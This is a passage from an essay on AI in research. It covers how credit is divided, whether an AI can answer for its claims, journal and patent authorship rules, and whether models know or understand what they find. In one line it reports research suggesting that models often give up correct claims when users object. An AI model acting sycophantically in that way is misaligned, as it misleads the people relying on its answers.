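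The other explanation is that people give credit for effort, intention or risk, and that an AI contributes little of these even when it produces the same text. He and colleagues gave participants no details about the partner, so only the text contributed was the same. Participants presumably pictured a colleague spending an afternoon on proofreading that an AI does in seconds, which would explain why spelling and grammar produced the largest effect in the survey. In their comments, participants mentioned human effort but never an AI's. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) also notes earlier research in which people judged who owned a creation by originality, effort and control rather than by the amount of activity alone.

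An AI gets more credit for writing a text when nobody requested it. Intention explains this better than effort, since a request doesn't change how hard the AI works. In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) argues that human authorship depends on whether a person's reasons shape the work as it develops, not on how many steps the person does by hand. The person has to be able to form, reflect on, revise and act on those reasons along the way, and to reject the direction that the system takes by default.

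The mathematician meets these conditions because she gave up induction for a reason and sent the faulty proof back. Robin only skimmed the post, and so barely meets them. When an AI writes a text unasked, no user's reasons have shaped it, so the user has little claim to it. However, Cao describes what authorship should require and doesn't test how people assign it.

There is less evidence about how risk affects credit. A colleague who contributes a bad idea may look foolish, and one participant said that whoever makes the final decision to publish takes on some responsibility and so earns some credit. Whether a collaborator must be able to answer for its claims is a separate question.

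None of these experiments varied effort, intention and risk separately. A simple test would tell some participants that the colleague spent ten minutes on the text and others that the colleague spent a week. If effort causes the gap, the colleague who spent ten minutes should get little more credit than the AI. For now, the evidence moderately favors the view that people are mostly judging effort and intention, with some prejudice against AI.

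Even if people do divide credit by effort, they may be wrong to, because effort is a poor basis for credit in an inquiry. A mathematician who thinks of the crucial lemma while brushing her teeth deserves as much credit for it as one who needed a year. By the same reasoning, the AI in the working session deserves credit for suggesting determinants, however little effort that took.

How to divide credit between a person and an AI depends on what the credit is for. One participant in He and colleagues' survey thought attribution was for deciding who gets paid, and on that view there is no reason to credit a machine. But readers also use credit to learn where an idea came from. If the mathematician leaves out the AI, readers will overestimate what she could have found by herself, and if a company leaves out the people who steered its agents, readers will overestimate what the agents can do. So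 people may be right to reward an AI less than a person for the same contribution, but that doesn't justify saying less about what the AI contributed.

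## Must a collaborator be able to answer for its claims?

Suppose the mathematician publishes her lemma and a reader finds a mistake in it. The reader will write to her rather than to the AI. She is answerable for the lemma, which means others can call on her to defend it, correct it and take responsibility for it. The AI did some of this in the working session, since it offered a proof and repaired it when she objected. But it has no job or grant to lose if the lemma is false, and its developer may have retired the model by the time anyone complains.

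Some philosophers conclude that an AI system cannot make claims at all. Journals and patent offices have mostly drawn the narrower conclusion that it cannot be an author or an inventor.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady build their argument on the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of what people do when they make a claim. It goes roughly as follows:

1. To assert something is to act. Someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper is committed to saying that it conducts electricity and is not aluminum, and to giving reasons if anyone objects.
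2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can make such a commitment. A two-year-old who strolls in and announces "The house is on fire" has not really claimed it, because the child doesn't grasp what follows, such as grabbing a favorite toy and running.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
4. A machine therefore cannot assert anything, and its output is not testimony.
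5. Its output can justify a belief only if at least one person vouches for it, which means accepting responsibility for its quality.

The problem of the "testimony gap" arises when nobody is in a good position to vouch for a machine. Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook it because someone has nearly always vouched for a machine before the user encounters it. On this account, a nurse who trusts a thermometer would be trusting the people who made and tested it.

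They compare AI output to Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor, but the parrot has not described anything.

The parrot also shows a weakness in the argument. If the bird is reliable, its squawk is a reason to believe that something is red, whether or not anyone has vouched for it. Sparrow and Flenady answer that whoever has watched the bird and relies on it is responsible for relying on it. This is true, but it makes the requirement very easy to meet, because a hermit who has watched the parrot for a year can vouch for it to himself. The argument is stronger when people pass claims on to others. The mathematician's readers did not see her session with the AI, so they need somebody who has checked the lemma or knows how far to trust the system.

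The claim that nobody can hold a machine responsible also needs support. Sparrow and Flenady defend it by arguing that responsibility makes sense only where we can imagine remorse and punishment. They say we tell remorse from irritation by a person's face and voice, and ask what it would mean for something like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. They grant that this argument is controversial and ask readers to accept only its conclusion, which they call a near consensus in AI ethics.

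That consensus is less secure than it sounds, because the people who share it disagree about the reasons, and some of those reasons might not apply to future systems. For instance, Sparrow and Flenady note that ChatGPT can report that red things are colored but can't stop at a red light. An AI system that drives a car can stop at one. The remaining objection is that nobody could hold the car responsible for failing to stop, but that is the claim the argument was supposed to support.

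### Anonymous notes, junior co-authors and companies

A hiker finds an unsigned note pinned to a tree, saying that the bridge ahead has collapsed. The hiker has good reason to turn back, even though nobody can find the writer. So a claim can justify a belief even when no one can be called on to defend it. A defender of the testimony gap could reply that the writer is still a person, who took on a commitment by writing the note and would deserve blame if it were a prank. That explains why the note is testimony, but the hiker's reason for believing it seems to be that people rarely write such notes unless they are true. An AI with a record of accurate claims could provide the same kind of reason.

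Co-authors are a harder test of this requirement because everyone counts them as collaborators. An undergraduate who spends a summer measuring samples may become an author of a paper whose theory she could not defend. Her supervisor will answer for most of the paper, but she can still answer for her own part by handing over her notebook or admitting that she mislabeled a sample, and she can lose a good reference if she was careless.

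Co-authors who did nothing wrong can also be held responsible. Cohen Ganot (2025), in *Scientific Muse and Misuse*, recalls a dispute over a 1986 immunology paper by David Baltimore, Thereza Imanishi-Kari and four colleagues. A postdoctoral researcher questioned the data, and investigators accused Imanishi-Kari of misconduct, but an appeals panel cleared her in 1996. Nobody suspected Baltimore of misconduct, but critics thought he was unwise to defend the work, and he resigned from a senior post.

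These cases suggest that a collaborator doesn't have to answer for everything, but human collaborators can usually answer for something. An AI can do part of what the undergraduate does, since a complete log of its work may be better than her notebook, but it can't lose a good reference through careless work. That risk makes people careful and gives others some reason to rely on them without repeating the work. The proof checker serves much of the same purpose in the mathematician's case, but nothing serves it when a patient asks about a rare disease.

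A company might be able to answer for claims that its model can't, because it can sign contracts, pay damages and publish corrections. Cohen Ganot argues that both authorship and legal liability should depend on who has control. Under this proposal, the AI is never an author, but the company or developer behind it might be a co-author when its system has contributed substantially to the research, and would then share liability for misconduct.

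Control is hard to divide in this way. A developer controls how a model behaves in general, while the user chooses the question and decides whether to publish the answer. A developer can also vouch for a system that is right 97% of the time without vouching for any particular sentence it produces. A company that tells users to check every answer is declining to vouch for individual sentences.

Making someone vouch for an AI system's claims can also be unfair. *When No One Owns the Judgment* borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame despite having little control. Sparrow and Flenady share this worry and add that a person who defends a claim by saying "the machine said so" has offered an excuse rather than a justification.

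They propose that communities decide who may vouch for which machines. A suitable person would have a record of sound judgment and some way to tell whether the machine is working properly, but would not always need to explain how it works inside. A community might later discover that it trusted the wrong machine or person, so they think people can work around the gap but never close it.

### What journals require of an author

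Medical journals had already tied authorship to accountability. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations for them, and ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* lists four criteria, all of which an author must meet:

- a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting its data
- drafting the work or critically reviewing its content
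- final approval of the version for publication
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that someone investigates and resolves any questions about it

If a mathematics journal used these criteria, the AI in the working session would have a fair claim to have contributed to the design, and it could easily draft a section. It could also write "I approve", but nobody could hold it to that approval. ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality, though it does not deny that they contribute.

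The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, reached the same conclusion soon after ChatGPT appeared. COPE (2023) gives two reasons: AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper, and because they are not legal entities, they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and license agreements. The legal reason is weaker, because legislators could change the law and a company can already do these things on a model's behalf.

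ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January. Under *Use of AI by Authors*, hiding the use of AI may count as misconduct in some circumstances, and authors may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. The citation rule goes beyond authorship because it prevents authors from supporting a claim by pointing to a chatbot's answer, which is close to what Sparrow and Flenady would recommend.

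ICMJE also recommends reporting an AI's help with writing in the acknowledgments, and its help with data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. The committee gives no example of an AI that supplied the main idea. A person who contributed only the main idea would have the chance to become an author, since the committee wants everyone who makes a substantial contribution to be able to take part in drafting and approving the paper.

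The newest systems have not changed this position much. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that AI tools that can perform research independently are not authors, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions, and that people should not call them scientists either. He says that scientists who use them must oversee them carefully, disclose what the tools contributed, and answer questions from other scientists and the public.

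The argument about authorship is stronger than the one about the word "scientist". Authorship formally includes accountability, while people use "scientist" both for anyone who does a certain kind of work and for members of a profession with duties. Research agents could be scientists in the first sense but not the second. Careful oversight may also be the hardest of the three duties. Nobody could have read everything that thousands of agents produced for the Navier–Stokes proof, so overseeing such a run has to mean checking its results and perhaps a sample of the rest.

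### The gluon paper

A physics paper published in February raised the question of who or what can be named in a byline. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) studies gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate the probability that particles will collide and produce certain others. Many had presumed that one family of these amplitudes was always zero at the simplest level of approximation. This family involves one gluon with negative helicity (roughly, its spin points against its motion) and any number with positive helicity.

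The usual argument that the amplitudes are zero fails when the particles' momenta line up in a special way, which is possible in a mathematical version of spacetime with two time dimensions. The amplitudes there are complicated, and the general expression for six gluons already has 32 terms. But in one region, where a single gluon decays into all the others, the expressions for three to six gluons reduce to short products.

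GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from OpenAI, conjectured a formula that extends this pattern to any number *n* of gluons. It multiplies *n* − 2 factors of the form

½(*s* + *s*′),

where *s* and *s*′ are each +1 or −1, depending on the momenta. Each factor is therefore 1, 0 or −1, and so is the whole product. A newer internal OpenAI model proved the formula. The physicists then checked it by hand with a standard recursive method and confirmed that it satisfies several conditions that any such amplitude must meet.

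The preprint's byline names four physicists and "Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI", as does OpenAI's announcement. In the newspaper commentary *What does generative AI mean for science?*, Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett take Weil to be standing in for the model. They note that the preprint server does not accept AI authors, and report that the physicists have openly credited ChatGPT with the key breakthrough.

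Read literally, however, the byline credits the company, which affects who answers for the paper. When a person signs for a model, somewhat as a guardian signs for a child, the model still answers for nothing. But a person who signs for a company commits an organization that can publish a correction. This would resemble Cohen Ganot's proposal, although the byline does not make clear how much responsibility OpenAI accepted. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* announces a second paper with the same form of byline.

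The physicists' own check probably matters more in practice than Weil's name. Because they verified the formula, they can defend it without appealing to the model or the company.

Middleton and colleagues also exclude AI from authorship because they see a scientific paper as one person's attempt to share new understanding with others, and an AI is not a person trying to connect with anyone. Even a perfectly accountable AI would therefore not be an author in their view. But many readers of the gluon paper presumably want to know whether the formula is right and where it came from, and neither depends on whether the model was trying to connect with them.

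### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) reversed the usual rule against AI authorship by inviting papers with AI systems as primary authors. It also used AI systems as reviewers. McDonald (2025), in *'Enhanced Games' of scientific research puts AI to the test*, reports that AI authorship was "not only allowed, but required" and that several Australian researchers were skeptical. According to Agents4Science, AI agents had to do most of the research and writing, so a paper that relied heavily on laboratory experiments by humans was ineligible.

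Three language models reviewed each of the 253 complete submissions. A human expert also assessed the 79 with the highest scores, and the program committee accepted 48. At the online meeting on October 22, human co-authors of 14 selected papers described the findings and what it was like to work with the agents.

The organizers thus gave AI systems the title of author without most of the duties. To simplify the process, Agents4Science had no stage for authors to reply to reviewers or revise their papers, which is when authors usually have to defend their claims. Since a language model can write a reply to a reviewer, the conference could have used such a stage to test how well AI authors defend and correct their work, even if they can't take responsibility for it.

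### When no human can answer either

A rule that authors must be human does not guarantee that anyone can answer for a paper. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) reports that at least 12 of the 42 papers he had to review for the program committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, were low in quality and relied heavily on AI. One received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance.

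In another case, language models wrote the entire submission, and its authors admitted that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether it would get past human referees, whose comments they planned to use to train their system. They could be punished for the paper even though they could not have defended any of it.

*When No One Owns the Judgment* calls this problem "unowned judgment" and finds it among reviewers as well. A reviewer who has a model polish the wording of a review can still defend every criticism, while one who submits the model's objections may not even be able to explain them. Knowing only that a reviewer used AI does not show which of these happened. The paper recommends identifying the judgments that a person must be able to explain, defend and correct. In a review, these might be the assessment of novelty, the main weaknesses and the final recommendation.

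Theoretical computer scientists are trying something similar for authors. ITCS, a conference in the field, allows only humans as authors and says its policy follows the 2026 policies of two larger conferences, STOC and FOCS. For 2027, STOC still allows authors to use AI, but it also requires a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

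The video is a better test than a signature, because the SODA authors could have signed without reading the paper but would then have had trouble explaining it. The test is still not very strict, since an author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote and doesn't have to answer unexpected questions in a recording.

### Credit rules for four levels of contribution

If an AI cannot be an author, papers still need a way to record what it did. Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, objects that most policies require authors to disclose only whether they used AI, so a grammar check and a hypothesis the AI generated independently lead to the same disclosure. He proposes four levels instead.

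| Level | What the AI does | Example | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Carries out computations that people specify | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Citation or mention in the methods section |
| Assistant | Suggests options from which a person chooses | A language model used for brainstorming | Acknowledgment with details of the model |
| Collaborator | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments, which people validate | "AI co-scientist" systems | Structured statement of the AI's contribution |
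| Autonomous discoverer | Conducts research from start to finish | Autonomous laboratories | Mandatory AI contributor section and a statement of human accountability |

Caparelli Piochi considers the line between assistant and collaborator the most consequential, but it is hard to draw. In the working session, the AI suggested an option and the mathematician decided to pursue it, so the AI was an assistant. But that option was the main idea of the proof, which sounds like a collaborator's substantive intellectual input.

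He also assumes that autonomy, intellectual contribution and opacity increase together, but they often don't. AlphaFold is at the lowest level, but nobody can fully follow how it arrives at a protein's shape. The model that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture belongs near the highest level, since people chose only the problem, yet people can check its proof line by line. Any disclosure should therefore list opacity separately.

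His treatment of opaque results is more useful. When nobody can explain an AI's reasoning, he would hold the authors responsible for how they tested the result, for being honest about the tests' limits, and for deciding to publish. Authors can reasonably promise this much. It is weaker than the mathematician's answerability, because they can say how they checked a claim but not why it is true.

For a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, he would give authorship to humans and list the AI in the contributor section, because prizes go to the people who built a telescope and not to the telescope. But this comparison seems to favor the developers who built the AI over the scientists who used it. It also treats a system that he calls an autonomous discoverer as an instrument.

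*Credit Where Credit Is Due* describes an AI as a collaborator but denies that it should be an author. One reason to have a formal category for AI collaborators is that prohibition alone gives researchers an incentive to hide what an AI did. Caparelli Piochi cites a study of 950,000 papers that estimated AI use at 9–16% and disclosure at under 3%, and a survey of 416 researchers in which 37% had used AI for manuscripts and 14% reported disclosing it.

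### What mathematicians disclose

More recent figures come from *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026). De Bie, a mathematician, opened every new preprint in classical analysis and representation theory from September 14 to 18, 2026, and did the counting by hand.

| AI statement | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| The authors used no AI | 6 | 3.9% |
| They used AI only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
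| They used AI for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

Of the 67 papers with a statement, 53 (79%) reported using AI for the mathematics itself. The results were nearly identical in the two fields. De Bie thinks the true share of papers with such use is probably above 34.9%. This is plausible because authors who left out a statement may have used AI and preferred not to mention it.

De Bie then wrote to everyone who had written the 152 papers, about 300 people, and had received 33 replies when he published the count. Several people promised to add a statement. Some refused to name the model they had used. One said an AI had found a connection they had never noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers.

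This sample covers one week in two fields, shortly after the news about Navier–Stokes, so it can't show what mathematicians in general do. But it shows that many of them will publicly describe an AI's part in the mathematics even though no rule makes it an author. These descriptions may not be very informative. De Bie recommends specifying which theorem or section the AI worked on and whether it explored, proved or reviewed. A reader who finds a mistake could then ask the authors how they checked that step.

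Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) argue in *AI and Mathematical Research* that disclosure will not be enough. They think a published result is no longer enough to determine who its authors are, because people can now publish a correct theorem without contributing much to it or understanding it. They want to make human contributions and responsibilities as visible as possible, and they insist that nobody can delegate responsibility for correctness to an AI.

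### Inventors

US patent law excludes AI systems for a different reason. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an inventor must be a natural person, meaning a human being, so an AI system would not qualify even if it could answer for the invention.

The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) applies the same test to AI-assisted inventions as to any other. An inventor must have conceived the invention, which requires a specific and settled idea of the complete solution, not merely a goal or a research plan. The office compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. It accepts that they may "generate ideas" but says they remain tools.

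The guidance replaced a February 2024 version, which had borrowed a test for joint inventors. The test's requirements include a significant contribution from each person. The USPTO now applies the test only when several humans are involved, reasoning that one person and an AI cannot be joint inventors.

Suppose a chemist asks an AI for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and the AI produces one that works. Perhaps nobody invented the molecule, since the chemist began with only a goal and the AI cannot be an inventor. Or perhaps the chemist conceived it on reading and understanding the answer. The USPTO does not discuss such a case, but it says that the inventor of a new plant variety must have both contributed to creating the plant and appreciated that it is unique.

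The United Kingdom has a similar rule. Stephen Thaler, who also brought the American case, had named his AI system DABUS as the inventor of two products. In December 2023, the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an inventor must be a natural person. The judges added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

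An applicant who names an AI as the inventor gets no patent, but may get one if they call the same AI a tool. A patent application that describes an AI as a tool is therefore poor evidence of what the AI contributed.

### Collaboration without authorship

Most of these rules deny AI systems authorship or inventorship without settling whether they can be collaborators. Human research already has many contributors who are not authors. ICMJE mentions people who critically reviewed a study proposal or collected data, and nobody would call them tools. The language around the rules often goes further, as when COPE refers to "AI tools" or the USPTO calls AI systems instruments. But the reasons they give concern responsibility and legal status, and don't show that an AI contributed nothing of its own. The USPTO expressly allows that an AI may have had the ideas.

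Requiring answerability in every role in an inquiry seems too strict. Evans, Robbins and Bryson hold that collaborators must have a similar capacity for agency or responsibility. If they are right, the reason for excluding AI systems from authorship also excludes them from collaboration. But a ten-year-old who notices a pattern that her mother, a mathematician, goes on to prove has contributed to finding it, although nobody would hold the child responsible for an error in the paper. Answerability matters mainly for those who vouch for a claim, and an inquiry can go well even if only some participants do so.

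The importance of being able to answer for claims also depends on how easily the other collaborators can check what the AI produces. Turturean could take responsibility for the Aaronson–Ambainis proof with some confidence because Lean had accepted it. A doctor who took responsibility for an AI's advice on an unusual patient might have no good way to check it.

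## Must a collaborator understand what it finds?

People can vouch for a proof before anyone understands it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found by working with Claude. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) reports that the announcement was four pages long and the proof was an archive of 17 million lines of Lean code. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that members of the Lean community independently checked the code before people had time to see how the argument works.

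Producing a true result, knowing it and understanding it are different achievements. A stopped clock shows the right time twice a day, but it doesn't know the time. Knowledge also requires good grounds, though on many accounts a reliable source is enough. Aaronson, for example, could know from a proof checker and other experts that his conjecture is true before he understood the proof. Understanding a result means grasping why it is true and being able to use that insight, for instance to see what would change if one assumption were different.

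We usually expect a colleague to have some understanding of what they find. If a co-author proposed a lemma but couldn't suggest any reason it might be true, we would wonder where it came from.

### Microscope, muse and agent of understanding

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They argue that scientists would still want to understand how the predictions come about. To explain what the oracle leaves out, they use an account by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, in which scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognize without exact calculations. Someone who understands gases can tell that heating a sealed can raises the pressure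 inside, without solving an equation. A program that outputs the correct pressure for any can might lack this understanding.

Krenn and colleagues then distinguish three ways in which a machine can contribute to understanding:

- **As a computational microscope**, it shows people what experiments can't yet reach. Simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein, for instance, changed how biologists think about the sugars called glycans.
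- **As a source of inspiration**, it surprises people into having a new idea. Researchers computing how ammonia behaves under high pressure expected a dense phase of NH₃ and instead found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. They recognized this as spontaneous ionization, familiar from the chemistry of acids, and it has become a general principle that chemists can apply without running a simulation.
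- **As an agent of understanding**, it does the generalizing itself and carries the idea over to new phenomena. Krenn and colleagues found no example of this in 2022, either in the literature or among the dozens of scientists they asked.

In the first two roles, only a person understands what is found. The AI in the working session was at least a source of inspiration, because it suggested determinants and the mathematician then worked out why they helped.

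Krenn and colleagues offer two conditions for the third role, either of which they consider sufficient. One is that the machine can recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context. The mathematician could test this by asking the AI what would happen to the lemma in clock arithmetic, where 12 counts as zero. An AI that understood the proof should see, without recalculating everything, that the zero case would come up more often and might need more care.

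The other condition is that the machine can transfer its understanding to a human expert. They propose a test in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a human referee then questions the two separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of the teacher's explanations from that of the student's in a variety of contexts, the teacher understands the theory.

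Read literally, the test would also pass a bad teacher whose student ends up equally confused. Krenn and colleagues presumably require non-trivial explanations to exclude this case, but then the referee has to be able to recognize a good explanation. The test is also weak when a language model explains a well-known theory, because the model has probably learned from thousands of human explanations of it. It works much better for a new result, which nobody has explained before.

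The best-known results of 2026 had no referee of this kind, so we have to judge them by what happened afterwards. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof comes closest, since experts reworked it within days with some help from Claude models, although they did part of the explaining themselves. In the gluon paper, a model conjectured the general formula and the physicists verified it by their own methods, which fits the role of inspiration better. The CRISPR-like system doesn't meet the test, because nobody could yet say what it does. The Riemann proof had not met it by late November either. DeepTech reports that mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere had started writing a human-readable guide. This may become the best example so far of an agent of understanding if Claude can answer their questions about the argument, but if they have to decode the archive by themselves, it will be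 more like an unusually difficult dataset.

Failing the test would not prove that a machine lacks understanding, since the conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary. But Krenn and colleagues also write that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it, even if it is far beyond what experts know. This seems too optimistic. A professor of topology understands many things that she could not explain to a bright ten-year-old in an afternoon, and an AI might one day be that far ahead of the professor.

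### Reliability without reasons

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models do not have knowledge in the full sense. Externalists hold that a reliable process can be enough to justify a belief, even if the believer knows nothing about the process. Internalists require the believer to have access to the reasons. Hila thinks that a society needs both kinds of justification, but that only the internalist kind produces knowledge, which he calls reflective knowledge. People with reflective knowledge understand the basis on which a claim counts as true, and where they lack that basis, they keep evaluating how reliable their sources are. They have a duty to do both in their areas of competence.

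On this account, a language model is like a good courier. It reliably passes on information that other people have already justified.

This fairly describes a chatbot that gives someone the boiling point of ethanol, but not a model that produces a new proof, because nobody had established the reasons in the proof beforehand. Hila could reply that the people who check the proof supply the reflective justification afterwards. They may, but a proof is made of reasons, and the model wrote them. The disagreement is then about whether producing reasons and repairing them when they fail counts as having access to them.

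Hila also worries that when a model's answers are nearly always right, people have less incentive to understand them, and that those who stop trying end up with less justified beliefs of their own. This argument doesn't depend on whether a model knows anything. It becomes more pressing as models improve, because users with fewer errors to catch have less need to think about the subject.

*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from the University of Toronto, says that the outputs of language models fall short of knowledge because they lack reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment. Resistance to revision presumably means that someone who knows a thing does not drop it whenever another person objects, and research on sycophancy suggests that models often do. The paper accepts that models are good at recognizing patterns and developing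 hypotheses, but it considers reflective control a distinctly human function. It therefore proposes a "Knowledge-Building Partner", an AI system that supports inquiry without claiming any epistemic authority.

This proposal makes sense for the mathematician, who treated the AI's output as something to work on and never as a verdict. It also shows that one can call an AI a partner while denying that it knows anything. But the claim that reflective control belongs to humans is hard to reconcile with runs in which copies of a model supervise one another and decide what to prove next. People can also give authority to a system that claims none. For example, the patient with the rare disease may believe everything a chatbot says, even if it begins each answer by recommending a doctor.

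### The case for AI knowledge

Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the boldest argument on the other side in *Going Whole Hog*. They start from the everyday observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then add connections that people rely on all the time, such as that answering questions correctly is evidence of knowledge, that actions are evidence of intentions, and that anything with intentions has goals. They conclude that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents that can know, believe, want and plan.

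Cappelen and Dever respond to the common objection that a language model is "just autocomplete". A van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, but nobody infers that it is just pigment, so the claim that a model is just autocomplete needs a separate argument. They also deny that strange mistakes show the absence of a mind. Children make things up, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they say, but we don't doubt that they have thoughts.

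In their best argument, someone called Adam grants that Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. Teachers set exams because correct answers are evidence of what students know. If Adam accepts this for students but not for Claude, he needs a reason to treat them differently. He also can't explain why Claude keeps answering geography questions correctly, so he has no reason to ask it again.

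Cappelen and Dever say they offer evidence of understanding, not a definition of it. Philosophers have described imaginary systems that behave as if they understand but don't. In John Searle's Chinese Room, for example, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following rules. Cappelen and Dever compare these cases to the possibility that Jones, found standing over a corpse with a knife, is innocent. He might be, but the knife is still strong evidence against him.

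How strong this evidence is depends on the circumstances. If Jones is an actor and the corpse is lying on a stage, the knife is very weak evidence. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so we should expect their output to look like the work of someone who understands, whether or not the models do. This is the sort of reason Adam needs for treating Claude differently, though it doesn't refute Cappelen and Dever.

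### What people attribute to a chatbot

One of Cappelen and Dever's premises is that people are excellent at detecting mental states, so that if many people judge that a chatbot believes or says something, this is strong evidence that it does. This premise can be tested. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) found experimentally that the way language models are presented changes which mental capacities people attribute to them.

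A good detector should give the same reading for the same object, so this counts against the premise. It is not decisive, because a flattering introduction also affects how intelligent people think a new colleague is, and they would still be right that the colleague has a mind. The result is more damaging when people have little to go on except the introduction. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical theories have assumptions about humans built in, but adds that ordinary judgments about chatbots reflect such assumptions too. If so, neither the theories nor the judgments are a neutral starting point.

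The meaning of "know" also varies between experiments. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes experiments in which about 300 people saw models' explanations for their answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions. Some groups saw the original explanations, and others saw versions that varied in length and in how they expressed uncertainty. In a study like this, thinking that a model knows something means thinking that it has the right answer. A participant could be confident that GPT-4o knows who won a battle and also be sure that it has no mind. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), a survey that invited philosophers and computer scientists to take part, separates some of these issues by asking whether language models have knowledge now, whether they could have it in theory, and whether the word needs a separate definition for non-humans.

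The philosophers' disagreement also comes partly from using "knowledge" in different senses. When Hila denies that models have knowledge, Hila means reflective knowledge, which requires access to reasons. When Cappelen and Dever say that Claude knows the capital of Spain, they use "knows" in the ordinary sense, as a geography teacher would. Both claims could be true of Claude. They do disagree about justification, since Cappelen and Dever argue that language models have evidence that justifies their beliefs, while Hila would ask whether a model can reflect on that evidence.

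The word "understand" causes a similar confusion. Cappelen and Dever start from the claim that ChatGPT understands a question, while Krenn and colleagues ask whether a machine understands why something is so. A child can understand the question "Why is the sky blue?" without knowing the answer. So even if ChatGPT does understand questions, that is little evidence that it understands why things are so.

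Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes of this kind to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. If so, another impressive result is unlikely to settle them. But the mathematician can check whether the AI can say what would go wrong with the lemma under a different assumption without waiting for the disputes to be settled, and people on both sides could agree about what she found.

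### A proof that a machine can check and nobody can explain

Knowledge and understanding are easier to separate in mathematics than in most fields. A proof checker can remove nearly all doubt about a theorem even when no one understands why it is true. In medicine, by contrast, understanding how a drug acts in the body may be part of the reason for believing that it works.

Many mathematicians think this misses the point of their subject. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of June 2, 2026, which grew out of a September 2025 conference at Leiden University, takes a similar view. Universiteit Leiden (2026) introduced it by asking what happens if a proof is the work of an algorithm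 that no one fully understands. The declaration appeared shortly after an OpenAI model had solved a famous problem in geometry (Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed.

The declaration says that proofs give certainty and also impart understanding of why their conclusions are true. It warns that automation could permanently destroy some of the broader understanding of the field. As one remedy, it suggests that mathematical organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in results obtained with automated techniques. It also says that credit and responsibility should stay with humans. These demands are separate, because a person can take responsibility for a proof without being able to describe its central argument. The Riemann proof shows why one might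 want both.

A survey from the autumn shows how younger mathematicians see the matter. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, collected answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives several of the percentages:

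| Question | Less favorable answer | More favorable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | Decreased: 69.9% | Increased: 9% |
| Motivation to do research | Lower: 77% | Higher: 10% |
| Getting a tenure-track job | Harder: 76% | Easier: 7% |
| Using AI for research | Dislike it: 55% | Like it: 31% |

The question most relevant to collaboration was about "proof digestion", the work that takes a proof from formal validation to deep understanding by the community, such as giving talks and writing survey articles. According to DeepTech, more than half of the respondents would not want a career in mathematics if proof digestion became the main creative task for humans. Yet when asked why they do mathematics, they chose understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty more often than solving problems.

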